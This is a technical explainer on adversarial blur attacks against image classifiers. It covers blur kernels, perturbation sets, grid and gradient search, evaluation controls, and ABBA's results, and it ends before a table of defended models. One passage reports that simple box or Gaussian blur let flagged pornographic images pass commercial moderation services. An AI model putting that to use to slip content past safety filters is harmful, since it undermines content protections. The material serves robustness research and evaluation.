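# Adversarial motion blur and defocus blur: attacks on image classifiers, training against them, and tests on real blur

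## How motion and focus errors blur an image, and what makes a blur adversarial

An adversarial blur attack searches for blur settings that make an image classifier fail while the picture still passes for an ordinary blurred photograph. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class, such as "cup" or "sports car", from a fixed list. The settings may be the path of a moving object, the shake of a camera, the focus of a lens, or the weights the attacker uses to mix neighbouring pixels. Most published attacks date from 2020 and 2021.

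Earlier attacks on classifiers mostly added faint noise of a kind that rarely occurs in photographs. Cameras produce blur all the time, and Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) gave this as a reason for building ABBA, the motion-blur attack in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*. An engineer who expects no attacker may therefore still care about adversarial blur, because searching for blurs that fool a model can turn up failures that a random sample would miss. It is less clear whether training on those blurs helps a model with real camera shake and focus errors, and how much it reduces accuracy on sharp pictures.

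### Motion blur

A camera collects light for as long as its shutter is open. If nothing moves, every instant of the exposure adds the same picture and the sum is sharp. If something moves, each instant adds a slightly shifted picture and the sum is a smear. Write F(t) for the picture that the lens projects at instant t, and τ for the length of the exposure. The recorded image is

B = (1/τ) ∫ F(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ,

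and averaging N instants, evenly spaced through the exposure, gives a workable approximation:

B ≈ (1/N) Σ F(tᵢ), for i = 1 to N.

Deblurring researchers make training images this way. Mahmud, Noki and colleagues (2025), in *SloMoDeblur*, filmed with a phone at 240 frames per second and averaged runs of 30 frames to imitate an exposure of 1/8 second. The approximation gets worse when an object close to the lens moves very fast, because it jumps between frames and the smear breaks into steps. The team left a comparison with true long exposures to later work.

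For one simple kind of motion the average turns into a standard operation. Suppose that everything in view slides along the same path. Each instant then contributes the sharp picture I moved by some displacement z, and a pixel p of the result is

B(p) = Σ k(z) · I(p − z),

where the sum runs over all displacements and k(z) is the share of the N instants that the picture spent at displacement z. This operation is a convolution, and the table of weights k is the blur kernel. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Motion-Blurred QR Codes*, give the continuous version: the kernel records the fraction of the exposure time spent at each displacement, so its weights add up to 1. At constant speed the picture spends equal time everywhere on the path and all weights are equal, which makes a uniform kernel. If the hand holding the camera slows down halfway, weight piles up there. The order of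 the positions drops out altogether, so a movement and its exact reverse leave the same photograph.

In a row of eight pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, a sharp edge might be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, with more black to the left and more white to the right. A uniform kernel five pixels long, centred on each pixel, replaces each value with the mean of itself and its two neighbours on each side. The row becomes 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1, which turns the edge into a ramp.

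In optics, the kernel is called the point spread function. Blurring a picture that is black except for one bright pixel produces the pattern of the kernel itself, such as a short line for straight motion or a scribble for an unsteady hand.

Zeng and colleagues point out that a blur does not reduce to a single convolution if the centre of rotation moves during the exposure, though the exposure integral still holds. Their integral assumes that nothing moves in front of anything else, that the lighting stays constant and that no pixel saturates. In *Recent Progress in Image Deblurring*, Wang and Tao (2014) place a nonlinear camera response after the blur, so the light mixes before the camera converts it to pixel values. Convolving a finished picture file puts these steps in the wrong order, but most deblurring researchers accept the error for simplicity.

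### Defocus blur, and where each blur falls

A lens brings one distance into exact focus. Light from a nearer or farther point lands on the sensor as a small disk called the circle of confusion. The textbook point spread function for defocus is therefore a uniform disk, equal to 1/(πR²) inside the radius R and zero outside. R grows with distance from the focal plane, and it grows faster for objects in front of the plane than for objects behind it.

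The disk is a simplified model of defocus. *FlashReFocus* (2026), a method for refocusing pictures, uses it and lists what it omits: aperture shape, lens aberrations, occlusion, and in-camera steps such as tone mapping. *Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices* (2026) argues for a Gaussian kernel instead, whose weights fade smoothly from the centre rather than stopping at an edge. A classifier's results on blur made with one kernel may not hold for the other.

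How much of the frame blurs depends on the cause. When an object moves quickly in front of a still camera, only that object blurs. Wang and Tao show a moving bus with clear surroundings. Camera shake also blurs the static background, as Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Image Deblurring*, but the amount varies across the frame. When the camera shifts sideways, objects close to the lens move much farther across the picture than distant ones, and when it rolls, the smear gets longer with distance from the axis of rotation. Defocus blur depends on the depth of the scene, so a face can be sharp while the wall behind it is blurred. These causes can also combine, for instance when a car speeds past outside the range of focus.

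Choosing a blur kernel for an attack also means assuming what physically caused the blur. One kernel for the whole image is a fair model of slight camera movement in front of a distant scene, but a poor model of a bus moving through the scene.

### What makes a blur adversarial

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as inputs that resemble the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. In the weaker, untargeted form, the attacker accepts any wrong class. A white-box attack finds such inputs using the target model's gradients, which show how a small change to each input number would raise or lower the model's error. (NIST uses the term more broadly, for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data.) An attacker without that access can build the image against a substitute model, and if the image also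 fools the target, this is called model transfer. Real-blur transfer instead means that robustness gained on synthetic blur carries over to photographs from a real camera.

The classic attack is additive. It takes a picture x and adds a perturbation d,

x′ = x + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where the norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the attacker's budget. The most common norm is simply the largest change to any pixel. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, set ε to 8/255 for the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection and to 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255 that is eight steps and four steps.

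A blur attack mixes pixels instead:

x′(p) = Σ k(p, q) · x(q), summed over the pixels q around p.

If the weights are never negative and add up to 1, a pixel's new value lies between the darkest and brightest pixels in its neighbourhood. The attacker can then only average existing pixels, but the result can still look unnatural. When Guo and colleagues gave every pixel its own weights, the images looked noisy, and they had to tie the weights together across whole regions to get something like motion blur.

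A pixel-by-pixel norm is of little use for setting the budget here. In the row of eight pixels above, the largest change is 0.4, or 102 of 255 steps. This is nearly 13 times the CIFAR-10 budget and more than 25 times the ImageNet budget, yet the result would pass for a slightly shaky photograph. The same kernel changes nothing on a patch of even blue sky. The norm therefore depends at least as much on how many strong edges the picture has as on how heavy the blur is. Faint noise that resembles no photograph, meanwhile, stays well within the budget. Guo and colleagues rejected the usual norms, along with the standard similarity scores PSNR and SSIM, because blurred and sharp pictures no longer line up pixel by pixel. They used BRISQUE, which rates how natural a picture looks without comparing it to an original.

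Blur also differs from faint noise in that it removes information about the class. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, count motion blur on an object among the "directed attacks", which use their perturbation budget to remove such information. Their example is a bird in flight, which is still the same species when blurred. But if the blur is long enough, nobody could identify the species, and a wrong answer is then hardly evidence of a flaw in the model. The set of allowed blurs therefore has to exclude blurs that strong.

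### The training objective and the two accuracies

Call that set T(x): the perturbation set, all the altered versions of the picture x that the attacker may choose from. For blur, it holds every picture that the allowed kernels, paths or focus settings can make out of x. Adversarial training then looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in T(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ],

where y is the true class, L is the loss (a number that is high when the model is wrong) and E is the average over pictures and their classes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularized this objective for additive perturbations, and Clarysse and colleagues write it with a general set, as here. The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the worst version of one picture. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts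 the model so that even the worst versions cost little.

If the loss were small for every member of T(x), no allowed attack could succeed. This guarantee covers only that set, so a model that withstands all straight smears of up to 15 pixels may still fail on curved ones. Mądry and colleagues bounded the largest pixel change and named richer notions of similarity between images as an important direction for later research. Adversarial blur is one attempt at such a notion.

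Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every blur in the perturbation set, so an image counts as an error if even one blur fools the model. Robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly. Croce and colleagues explain that a mathematical certificate gives a lower bound, often a loose one, while an attack gives only an upper bound, because a better search might have found more failures. A high robust accuracy measured with an attack may therefore just mean that the attack was weak.

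Papers on attacks tend to report the success rate instead, which is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. This rate depends on which images are counted. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those 80, the success rate is 50% among the images it originally got right and 60% among all 100, while robust accuracy is 40% in both cases.

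Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models ranked in RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture and found average losses between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the norm. For the 30 ImageNet models, the average loss was 8.5 points. All of these models were trained against norm-bounded noise, so the figures are a reason to check whether blur training also lowers clean accuracy, but they don't estimate by how much.

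### Average-case and worst-case blur

The standard test of classifiers on blur, ImageNet-C, involves no attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 types of synthetic corruption, including motion blur, defocus blur, noise, fog and compression, to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. Every model is tested on the same fixed files, and Hendrycks and Dietterich ask that nobody train on them. ImageNet-C's motion blur is narrower than the name suggests because it uses only straight-line kernels, as *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) notes.

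The benchmark scores a model's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, a common choice in 2019, made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on sharp pictures (23.9% against 43.5%). Summed over the five severities, it made 78% as many on motion blur and 75% as many on defocus blur. ResNet-50 lost much of its lead on blurred pictures, even though the blurs weren't chosen to cause errors.

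ImageNet-C measures what Hendrycks and Dietterich call average-case performance, which is accuracy averaged over corruptions that do not depend on the model. Robust accuracy is worst-case, so an image counts as correct only if the model classifies every allowed blur of it correctly. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a test has five blurred versions of each of ten images, and a model classifies 40 of the 50 correctly. Its average accuracy is 80%. Its worst-case accuracy is also 80% if all ten errors fall on two images, but 0% if one falls on each image.

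| Where the ten errors fall | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two images, wrong under all five blurs | 80% | 80% |
| Five images, each wrong under two blurs | 80% | 50% |
| Ten images, each wrong under one blur | 80% | 0% |

Breaking the results down by type of blur may not reveal the problem. In the last row, the first blur might fail on images 1 and 2, the second on images 3 and 4, and so on. Each blur then scores 80%, but an attacker who picks the blur separately for each image can make the classifier fail on all of them. Giving the attacker more blurs to pick from cannot raise worst-case accuracy.

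For a phone camera, average accuracy over realistic shakes is the better predictor of everyday errors, because camera shake is not chosen to fool the model. This holds only if the test blurs resemble real ones. Worst-case accuracy is the right measure when someone can choose the blur, or when a single failure would be serious even if the combination of movement and scene that causes it is rare.

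## Choosing which blurs to allow and searching for the worst one

Before running any attack, a tester has to choose which blurs to allow. The simplest choice is to apply one blur kernel to the whole image. Attacks that move the object and background separately, or that give every pixel its own kernel, can produce a wider range of blurs.

### What the constraints on a kernel prevent

Blur attacks usually forbid negative weights, require the weights to add up to 1 and limit the length of the kernel.

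A negative weight would mean that the camera collected a negative amount of light at some instant of the exposure. In practice, negative weights sharpen a picture. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, give a sharpening kernel with 2 at the centre and −1/4 at each of the four nearest neighbours. Its weights add up to 1, but it turns a pixel of 0.8 surrounded by pixels of 0.4 into 1.2, which is brighter than white, the maximum value of 1.

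If a blur kernel's weights added up to 0.9, the image would get 10% darker, and an attack might succeed because of the darkening rather than the blur. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026), a study of models that read chest X-rays, scales its kernels to sum to 1 so that the mean intensity stays the same.

The length limit keeps the true class visible. Clarysse and colleagues allowed smears of up to 15 pixels on 256-by-256-pixel bird pictures, and the birds were still recognizable at 20. A 15-pixel smear would cover almost half the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, so a kernel length is hard to interpret without the image size.

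These rules still allow kernels that are not blurs in the ordinary sense. A kernel with a single weight of 1 away from the centre shifts the picture without blurring it. Guo and colleagues excluded this case by requiring the largest weight to be at the centre, and they also capped the number of non-zero weights. But a kernel with a weight of 1/2 at the centre and another 1/2 ten pixels away can satisfy all of these rules and still produce a double image. For motion blur, the non-zero weights also have to lie along a connected path.

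The most common path is a straight line with equal weights, which has only two settings, length and angle. Knowing what moves can further limit the values to try. The chest X-ray study used lengths of 11, 21 and 31 pixels and only two angles, vertical for the diaphragm, which moves as the patient breathes, and horizontal for the wall of the heart.

### A kernel with one strength setting

Brückner and Lomuscio wanted to vary the strength of a blur continuously, because they use the kernel in proofs of robustness. They control the strength with a setting z between 0 and 1. At z = 0 the kernel is the identity, which has a 1 at the centre and zeros elsewhere, and leaves the picture unchanged. At z = 1 it is P, a kernel of the same size that applies the full blur.

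For a three-by-three blur at 45 degrees, P has 1/3 at the centre, 1/3 at the top right and 1/3 at the bottom left. Each entry of the new kernel is a straight-line function az + b that has to match the identity at z = 0 and P at z = 1. At the centre this gives b = 1 and a + b = 1/3, so a = −2/3 and the entry is 1 − 2z/3. At the two corners on the diagonal, b = 0 and a = 1/3, so the entry is z/3. The other six entries stay at zero. The rows of the kernel are

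(0, 0, z/3), (0, 1 − 2z/3, 0), (z/3, 0, 0).

The entries add up to 1 for every z, and none is negative. The same steps work for any blur P, and the general formula is

K(z) = (1 − z) · identity + z · P.

The kernel needs an odd number of pixels on each side, because an even-sized kernel has no central pixel and so cannot leave the image exactly unchanged.

For example, a small patch with a bright speck in the middle might have the rows (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) and (0.0, 0.1, 0.1). Only the speck and the top-right and bottom-left corners, 0.3 and 0.0, affect the new central pixel. At z = 0.5 the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the pixel becomes 0.6 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.65. At z = 1 it is the mean of the three values, 0.4. In between, it equals 0.9 − 0.5z.

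Every other pixel follows a straight line too, because convolution is linear. Write P ∗ x for the picture x convolved with P. Then

x′(z) = x + z · d, with d = P ∗ x − x.

A tester can blur the picture once and get every other strength by blending. The gradient is just as simple. Let g(p) be the rate at which the loss L changes when pixel p of the blurred picture gets brighter, which the usual gradient computation for a neural network supplies. By the chain rule,

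dL/dz = Σ g(p) · d(p), summed over all pixels p.

At the speck, d is −0.5. If g is −0.8 there, meaning that brightening the speck would lower the loss, the speck adds +0.4 to the sum. A positive total means slightly more blur raises the loss. This holds only near the current z, because g changes as the picture changes.

A z below 1 does not shorten the smear. K(z) describes a camera that stands still for a share 1 − z of the exposure and spends the rest moving along the whole path at constant speed. The photograph is a sharp copy laid over a fully smeared one. The difference is easy to see on the eight-pixel edge from the earlier example, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1:

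| Kernel | Weights | Blurred row |
|---|---|---|
| Five-pixel smear, z = 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 |
| Five-pixel smear, z = 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Three-pixel smear, z = 1 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1, 1 |

At z = 0.5 the edge keeps a jump of 0.6, while the three-pixel smear has no jump larger than about a third. Varying z for the five-pixel kernel never produces the three-pixel smear, so a model that withstands every z may still fail on that smear. To include shorter smears, a tester has to vary the smear length.

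### Letting the strength vary across the picture

The same blend can have a different strength at every pixel. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built such an attack for ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests ImageNet classifiers against attacks the models did not meet in training. Their Blur attack passes a Gaussian filter G over the picture and mixes the result with the original:

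x′(p) = (1 − z(p)) · x(p) + z(p) · (G ∗ x)(p).

A second Gaussian filter smooths the map of z values, so neighbouring pixels get similar amounts of blur. The attack takes 40 gradient steps and keeps every optimization variable within 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the chosen strength.

A map gives the attacker a large advantage over a single z, because the attacker can blur only where blurring hurts the classifier. A single z also blurs the pixels where blurring helps, which offsets some of the harm. The map for a picture 224 pixels square has 50,176 values of z, although the smoothing prevents neighbouring values from varying independently.

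Kaufmann and colleagues describe the attack as an approximation of motion blur. The approximation seems loose, since a Gaussian filter blurs equally in all directions and the blurred patches need not follow any object or movement. The benchmark's headline score, UA2, averages accuracy over eight core attacks, such as artificial snow, warping and JPEG artefacts. Blur is one of eleven extra attacks not included in that score, so a good UA2 score is not direct evidence of robustness to blur.

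### Searching for the worst blur

A grid search tries every kernel on a list and keeps the one with the highest loss. If the list covers the whole perturbation set, the search always finds the worst kernel in the set. Clarysse and colleagues tested each bird picture under all kernel sizes from 1 to 15, so no other attack within that set could have lowered their robust accuracy further. In training, where the search runs repeatedly, they tried only the even sizes.

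If the angle can vary too, seven odd lengths from 3 to 15 pixels and twelve angles 15 degrees apart make 84 kernels, so the model has to run 84 times for each picture. That is practical for a test. But if the perturbation set also includes the angles in between, the grid only approximates it. Turning a 15-pixel line by 15 degrees moves its ends almost two pixels, so long kernels need finer angle steps than short ones.

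Clarysse and colleagues considered skipping the search and applying the longest blur allowed, but decided against it because a neural network's loss need not rise steadily with severity. For example, suppose an image has stripes in which two white pixels (value 1) alternate with three black ones (value 0). A uniform kernel five pixels long always covers exactly one repeat of the pattern, so every pixel becomes 0.4 and the stripes vanish. A kernel seven pixels long covers one repeat plus two more pixels, so the values range from 2/7 to 4/7 and faint stripes return. A classifier that recognizes zebras by their stripes might therefore fail at five pixels and recover at seven.

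Taking the worst of k random draws is easier to program than a grid and works for any perturbation set. If a share f of the allowed blurs fools the model on some picture, k draws find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. For f = 1%, that is about 10% with ten draws and 63% with a hundred. Random search is adequate when failures are common, but poor when they are rare or the blur has many settings. In a comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues on ImageNet-UA, a randomized grid search that ran the model 1,000 times per picture left a UA2 accuracy of 74.1%, while gradient search lowered it to 7.2%. The gap should be far smaller for a straight-line kernel, because a grid can cover its two settings.

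Gradient ascent changes the settings step by step in the direction that raises the loss. The common version, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves any setting that leaves the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. It requires access to the model's gradients, and the settings must vary smoothly. The blend strength z varies smoothly, but the length of a line drawn on a pixel grid changes in jumps, so a sensible compromise is to use grid search for length and angle and gradients for the other settings.

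Gradient search can also get stuck. Kaufmann and colleagues found this when they tested additive noise on DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained without labels. Under PGD with a budget of 4/255, the larger version of DINOv2 still classified 15.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A stronger combination of gradient attacks reduced this to 0.0%. For a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial noise, the stronger attacks reduced accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

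In the PGD results, DINOv2's accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, while the ResNet-50's fell from 46.8% to 23.9%. If accuracy hardly falls as the budget grows, the search has probably failed to find the worst perturbation. For blur, a coarse grid search takes little compute and provides a second check on gradient ascent. If the grid finds a worse blur than gradient ascent did, the gradient result overestimates the model's robustness.

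An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to search by querying it. This is hardly a handicap for a kernel with one or two settings, since a grid search needs only those answers anyway. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for robustness tests, includes a Gaussian blur attack that searches along a line for the smallest blur that changes the label. Larger sets of blurs need a more efficient search. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) describes a program that learns from the model's answers which distortions to apply. With a Gaussian blur filter, it fooled a ResNet-50 on every ImageNet picture in the test, using 201 queries on average, compared with 166 for Gaussian noise.

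### The controls an attack needs

An attack result is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy on sharp pictures, on random blur of equal severity, and on the same blur applied to every picture.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 sharp pictures correctly, 70 under random blur and 45 under the worst blur found. Of the 55 errors under the worst blur, 10 were already present on the sharp pictures, 20 come from blur in general, and 25 come from the search. Without the random-blur comparison, an attack that simply blurs heavily would appear to have found an especially harmful blur.

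Random blur used as a control should be as severe as the attack's blur. If the attack can use any length up to 15 pixels and nearly always picks 15, random draws from the same range will average about 8, and some of the damage attributed to the search will be damage that any longer blur would have done. A fairer control keeps the length that the attack chose for each picture and draws only the angle at random. The results should include both a single draw and the worst of several draws that together use as many model runs as the attack.

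A fixed blur, such as the longest kernel at one angle, shows whether the search was needed. It also makes models comparable, since all are tested on the same images, whereas an attack produces different images for each model.

Random and optimized versions of a distortion can rank models in opposite orders. Kaufmann and colleagues measured the average accuracy of several ResNet-50 models on their eight core attacks, with and without optimization:

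| Training of the ResNet-50 | Random settings | Optimized settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| With DeepAugment, a method that distorts training pictures | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, against noise with a limited L2 norm | 43.2% | 13.9% |

Of the three models, the adversarially trained one does worst on random distortions and best on optimized ones. None of the eight attacks is a blur, so the numbers do not apply to blur, but anyone who claims that a model is robust to blur should say whether it passed a test with random blurs or optimized ones.

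Testing at one severity is not enough either. An earlier version of the ImageNet-UA paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), tested a model trained against L2-bounded noise on an attack that warps the picture. The model seemed robust at small distortions but not at larger ones. The paper's range of severities starts where an adversarially trained model under attack still does about as well as an ordinary model on unaltered pictures. It ends where the adversarially trained model's accuracy drops below 25% or where people become confused. Search can also matter more than severity. In the same paper, light snowflakes with optimized settings fooled a classifier more effectively than heavy random snowfall.

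People should also check whether they can still recognize the altered images. In a study by Kaufmann and colleagues, raters correctly classified 91.2% of images from the core attacks, compared with 95.4% of unaltered images. The study did not include the Blur attack, so it doesn't show whether people can recognize images at that attack's strength settings.

### Unoptimized blur against deployed systems

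Blur can defeat commercial systems without any optimization, which sets the baseline an adversarial attack has to beat. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three services that flag unsafe images: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They applied seven simple changes, including Gaussian blur and box blur, which replaces each pixel with the mean of a square around it. They counted an attack as successful only if the service flagged the original but passed the altered copy.

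In one experiment they blurred pornographic images with a range of radii and recorded whether any radius changed the output of OpenAI's service. The service had flagged 912 of the 1,000 originals. Of those 912, 86% got past it at some radius of box blur and 89% at some radius of Gaussian blur. With random noise, 100% got past.

Some of the changed answers behind these figures may have been reasonable, because there was no limit on how far the blurred image could depart from the original, and a heavy enough blur hides the content. An image also counted as a success if any radius worked, which amounts to a grid search over one setting, even though no single blur was optimized. Any one fixed radius would have an equal or lower success rate.

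To compare the three services, Alecci and colleagues did limit how much the blur could change each image. They used the strongest tested blur that kept a minimum structural similarity to the original. All three services let some altered images through, and they let more through when the required similarity was lower. This is a fixed-severity control as defined above, with severity matched for each image. It can miss cases where a weaker blur would have got an image past the filter.

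Tests of driving systems also use unoptimized blur. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests models that combine a camera with radar on Gaussian and median blur at fixed kernel sizes, and on vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur. Attacks limited to one kernel per image cannot produce radial or rotational blur, because the smear changes direction and length across the frame.

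## Motion blur that moves object and background separately in a photograph

ABBA blurs a photograph by shifting its main object and background along two separate straight paths, and searches for the combination that makes a classifier fail. The preprint *ABBA* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports results for both this attack and the less constrained one it was developed from, which gives every pixel its own kernel. Comparing them shows how much less successful the attack is when the blur has to look natural.

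### A kernel for every pixel

In the per-pixel attack, the N weights k(p, q) that mix the neighbours q into a pixel p can differ from one pixel to the next. A softmax function turns N unrestricted numbers u into legal weights:

k(p, q) = exp(u(p, q)) / Σ exp(u(p, r)), where the sum runs over the N pixels r around p.

The exponentials are positive and the division makes the weights add up to 1, so a search can change the u values freely without producing an invalid kernel. As in the previous section, the attack also caps the number of non-zero weights and requires a pixel's own weight to be the largest. It then follows the gradient of the loss with respect to all the kernels at once.

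Inception-v3, the first network that Guo and colleagues attacked, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels (89,401 pixels). With N = 15 weights per pixel, the attacker sets 1,341,015 weights.

With that much freedom, the attack can imitate noise. Suppose a patch of fabric has thin stripes, with pixel values alternating between 0.4 and 0.6 along a row, and each kernel covers 15 pixels of the row. The kernel centered on a dark pixel includes eight bright ones. Giving the dark pixel and those eight equal weights raises its value from 0.4 to (0.4 + 8 × 0.6)/9, or about 0.58. A bright pixel can drop to about 0.42 in the same way. The largest change is 45 of 255 brightness steps. The attacker can therefore choose almost any value between 0.4 and 0.6 for each pixel independently, and the rule about the largest weight barely limits that choice. The attack can't change a patch of uniform brightness, because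 every weighted mean there gives the same value.

### One path for the object, one for the background

To imitate motion, an attack has to decide what moves. Guo and colleagues run PoolNet, a network that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture, and turn its output into a mask S, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. ABBA then builds the blurred picture in four steps:

1. It cuts the picture x into an object layer, S · x, and a background layer, (1 − S) · x.
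2. It gives the object a translation θ₁ and the background a translation θ₂, each with a horizontal and a vertical part.
3. It divides both translations into N equal sub-motions and makes N copies of the scene. In copy i, the object has moved by iθ₁/N and the background by iθ₂/N.
4. It adds up the copies with weights that sum to 1, using one set of weights for all pixels in the object region and another for all pixels in the background region.

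If Oᵢ and Bᵢ are the shifted layers in copy i, the result is

x′(p) = Σ w(i) · [Oᵢ(p) + Bᵢ(p)], for i = 1 to N,

where w is the set of weights for the region that contains p. With N = 15 the attacker controls 15 weights for each region and two numbers for each translation, 34 in all, instead of 1.3 million. On the striped fabric, every dark pixel now gets the same new value and so does every bright one. The stripes can fade, but the attacker can no longer rewrite them pixel by pixel.

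As in an ordinary blur kernel, each weight stands for a share of the exposure, here counted separately for the object and the background.

Gradient search needs settings that vary smoothly, so ABBA moves its layers with a spatial transformer, a network component that interpolates between pixels to shift an image by a fraction of a pixel. If a pixel is 0.2 and its neighbour 0.8, a shift of a quarter of a pixel gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Each further hundredth of a pixel adds 0.006. This slope lets ABBA use the chain rule to compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the translations as well as the weights.

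The search itself comes from a noise attack, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, write its update as

g ← μg + ∇J/‖∇J‖₁,

where J is the loss and g a running sum of past gradients. Every variable then moves by a fixed step in the direction of the sign of g. In the noise attack the variables are pixels; in ABBA they are weights and translations. ABBA starts from the sharp picture and takes ten steps of 0.04, with a limit of 0.4 on each part of a translation. Ten steps in the same direction thus reach the limit exactly.

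### Success against ordinary classifiers

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on images from a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the development set had 1,000 images. The organizers collected new pictures, labelled them with a trained ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. Ordinary ImageNet models should therefore misclassify few of the original images, so for these models it matters little whether a success rate includes errors made before the attack. ABBA's success rate also fell to zero when its translation limit was zero.

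The table gives success rates from the supplement by Guo and colleagues, who generated all the images by attacking Inception-v3 and also tested them on three other networks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (white-box) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel kernels | 89.2% | 65.5% | 65.8% | 71.2% |
| ABBA | 65.6% | 31.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |
| ABBA, one path and kernel for the whole image | 62.4% | 29.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
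| ABBA, background only | 30.9% | 11.6% | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| ABBA, object only | 21.0% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 34.7% | 22.7% | 18.4% | 26.1% |
| Disk defocus blur | 30.0% | 16.8% | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| MI-FGSM noise | 97.8% | 47.1% | 46.4% | 47.7% |

Making the object and background share a blur kernel lowers the attack's success rate against Inception-v3 by about 24 percentage points and reduces transfer to other models by more than half. The attack is weakest when it blurs only the object, as when a still camera photographs a moving object, or only the background, as when the camera follows its subject. The success rates of these two versions add up to 51.9%, so at least 13.7% of the images fooled Inception-v3 only when both regions were blurred.

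Moving the object and background separately makes ABBA only modestly more successful than moving the whole image along a single path. The gain was 3 percentage points on Inception-v3 and 6 to 8 points when Guo and colleagues attacked the other three networks directly, where ABBA succeeded on 72% to 75% of images. Images made against Inception-v3 transferred to the other networks about equally well with one path or two. All four networks come from the same family of designs, so these figures do not show how well ABBA transfers to a very different model.

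Noise beats ABBA in every column of the table. The preprint reported that ABBA transfers better than MI-FGSM to ordinary models, but that claim depends on a weak version of MI-FGSM, which fooled Inception-v4 on only 23.9% of images. The 47.1% in the table comes from the implementation by Dong and colleagues, who allowed changes of only 16 brightness steps. The preprint allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 steps. Its version transferred less well despite the larger limit, perhaps because it stopped as soon as it had fooled Inception-v3.

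The comparison with other blurs has a similar problem, because it does not equalize severity. Guo and colleagues set every blur to 15, but that number is a standard deviation for the Gaussian, a kernel size for the disk and a count of copies for ABBA. The Gaussian images also changed with the target model. Those made against Inception-v3 fooled it 34.7% of the time, while those made against Inception-v4 fooled Inception-v3 only 14.2% of the time. A fixed blur would have produced the same images, and so the same success rate, in both cases. The difference fits the Gaussian attack in Foolbox, which searches for the smallest blur that changes the label. Blur that is only just strong enough to fool one model is less likely to fool a second, so the transfer rates probably understate what plain Gaussian blur can do. The supplement's tables also lack a control that uses random motion of the same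 length.

Larger limits make ABBA stronger. At the highest limits Guo and colleagues tried, 50 non-zero weights and a translation of 1.0, it fooled Inception-v3 on 94.8% of images and the other networks on 68% to 72%, but the images looked worse. They chose the defaults of 15 and 0.4 as a compromise after looking at many examples.

The direction of motion also seemed to matter, with attacks succeeding most often near 45 degrees. This is mostly an artefact of limiting the horizontal and vertical parts of the movement separately, which allows a diagonal movement to be up to √2 times as long as a horizontal one. Limiting the length of the path instead would allow a fairer comparison between directions.

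### Defences built for noise

ABBA looks stronger against models defended against adversarial noise. The networks in the next table include an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on noise made against several other models. HGD, the winning defence of the 2017 contest, passes each picture through a denoising network before classifying it, and the runner-up randomly resizes and pads the picture. The last column shows a ResNet-152 trained on adversarial noise, with extra layers that smooth its internal features. TI-DIM, the strongest noise attack that Dong and colleagues tested, randomly resizes the picture during the search and smooths the gradient before each step.

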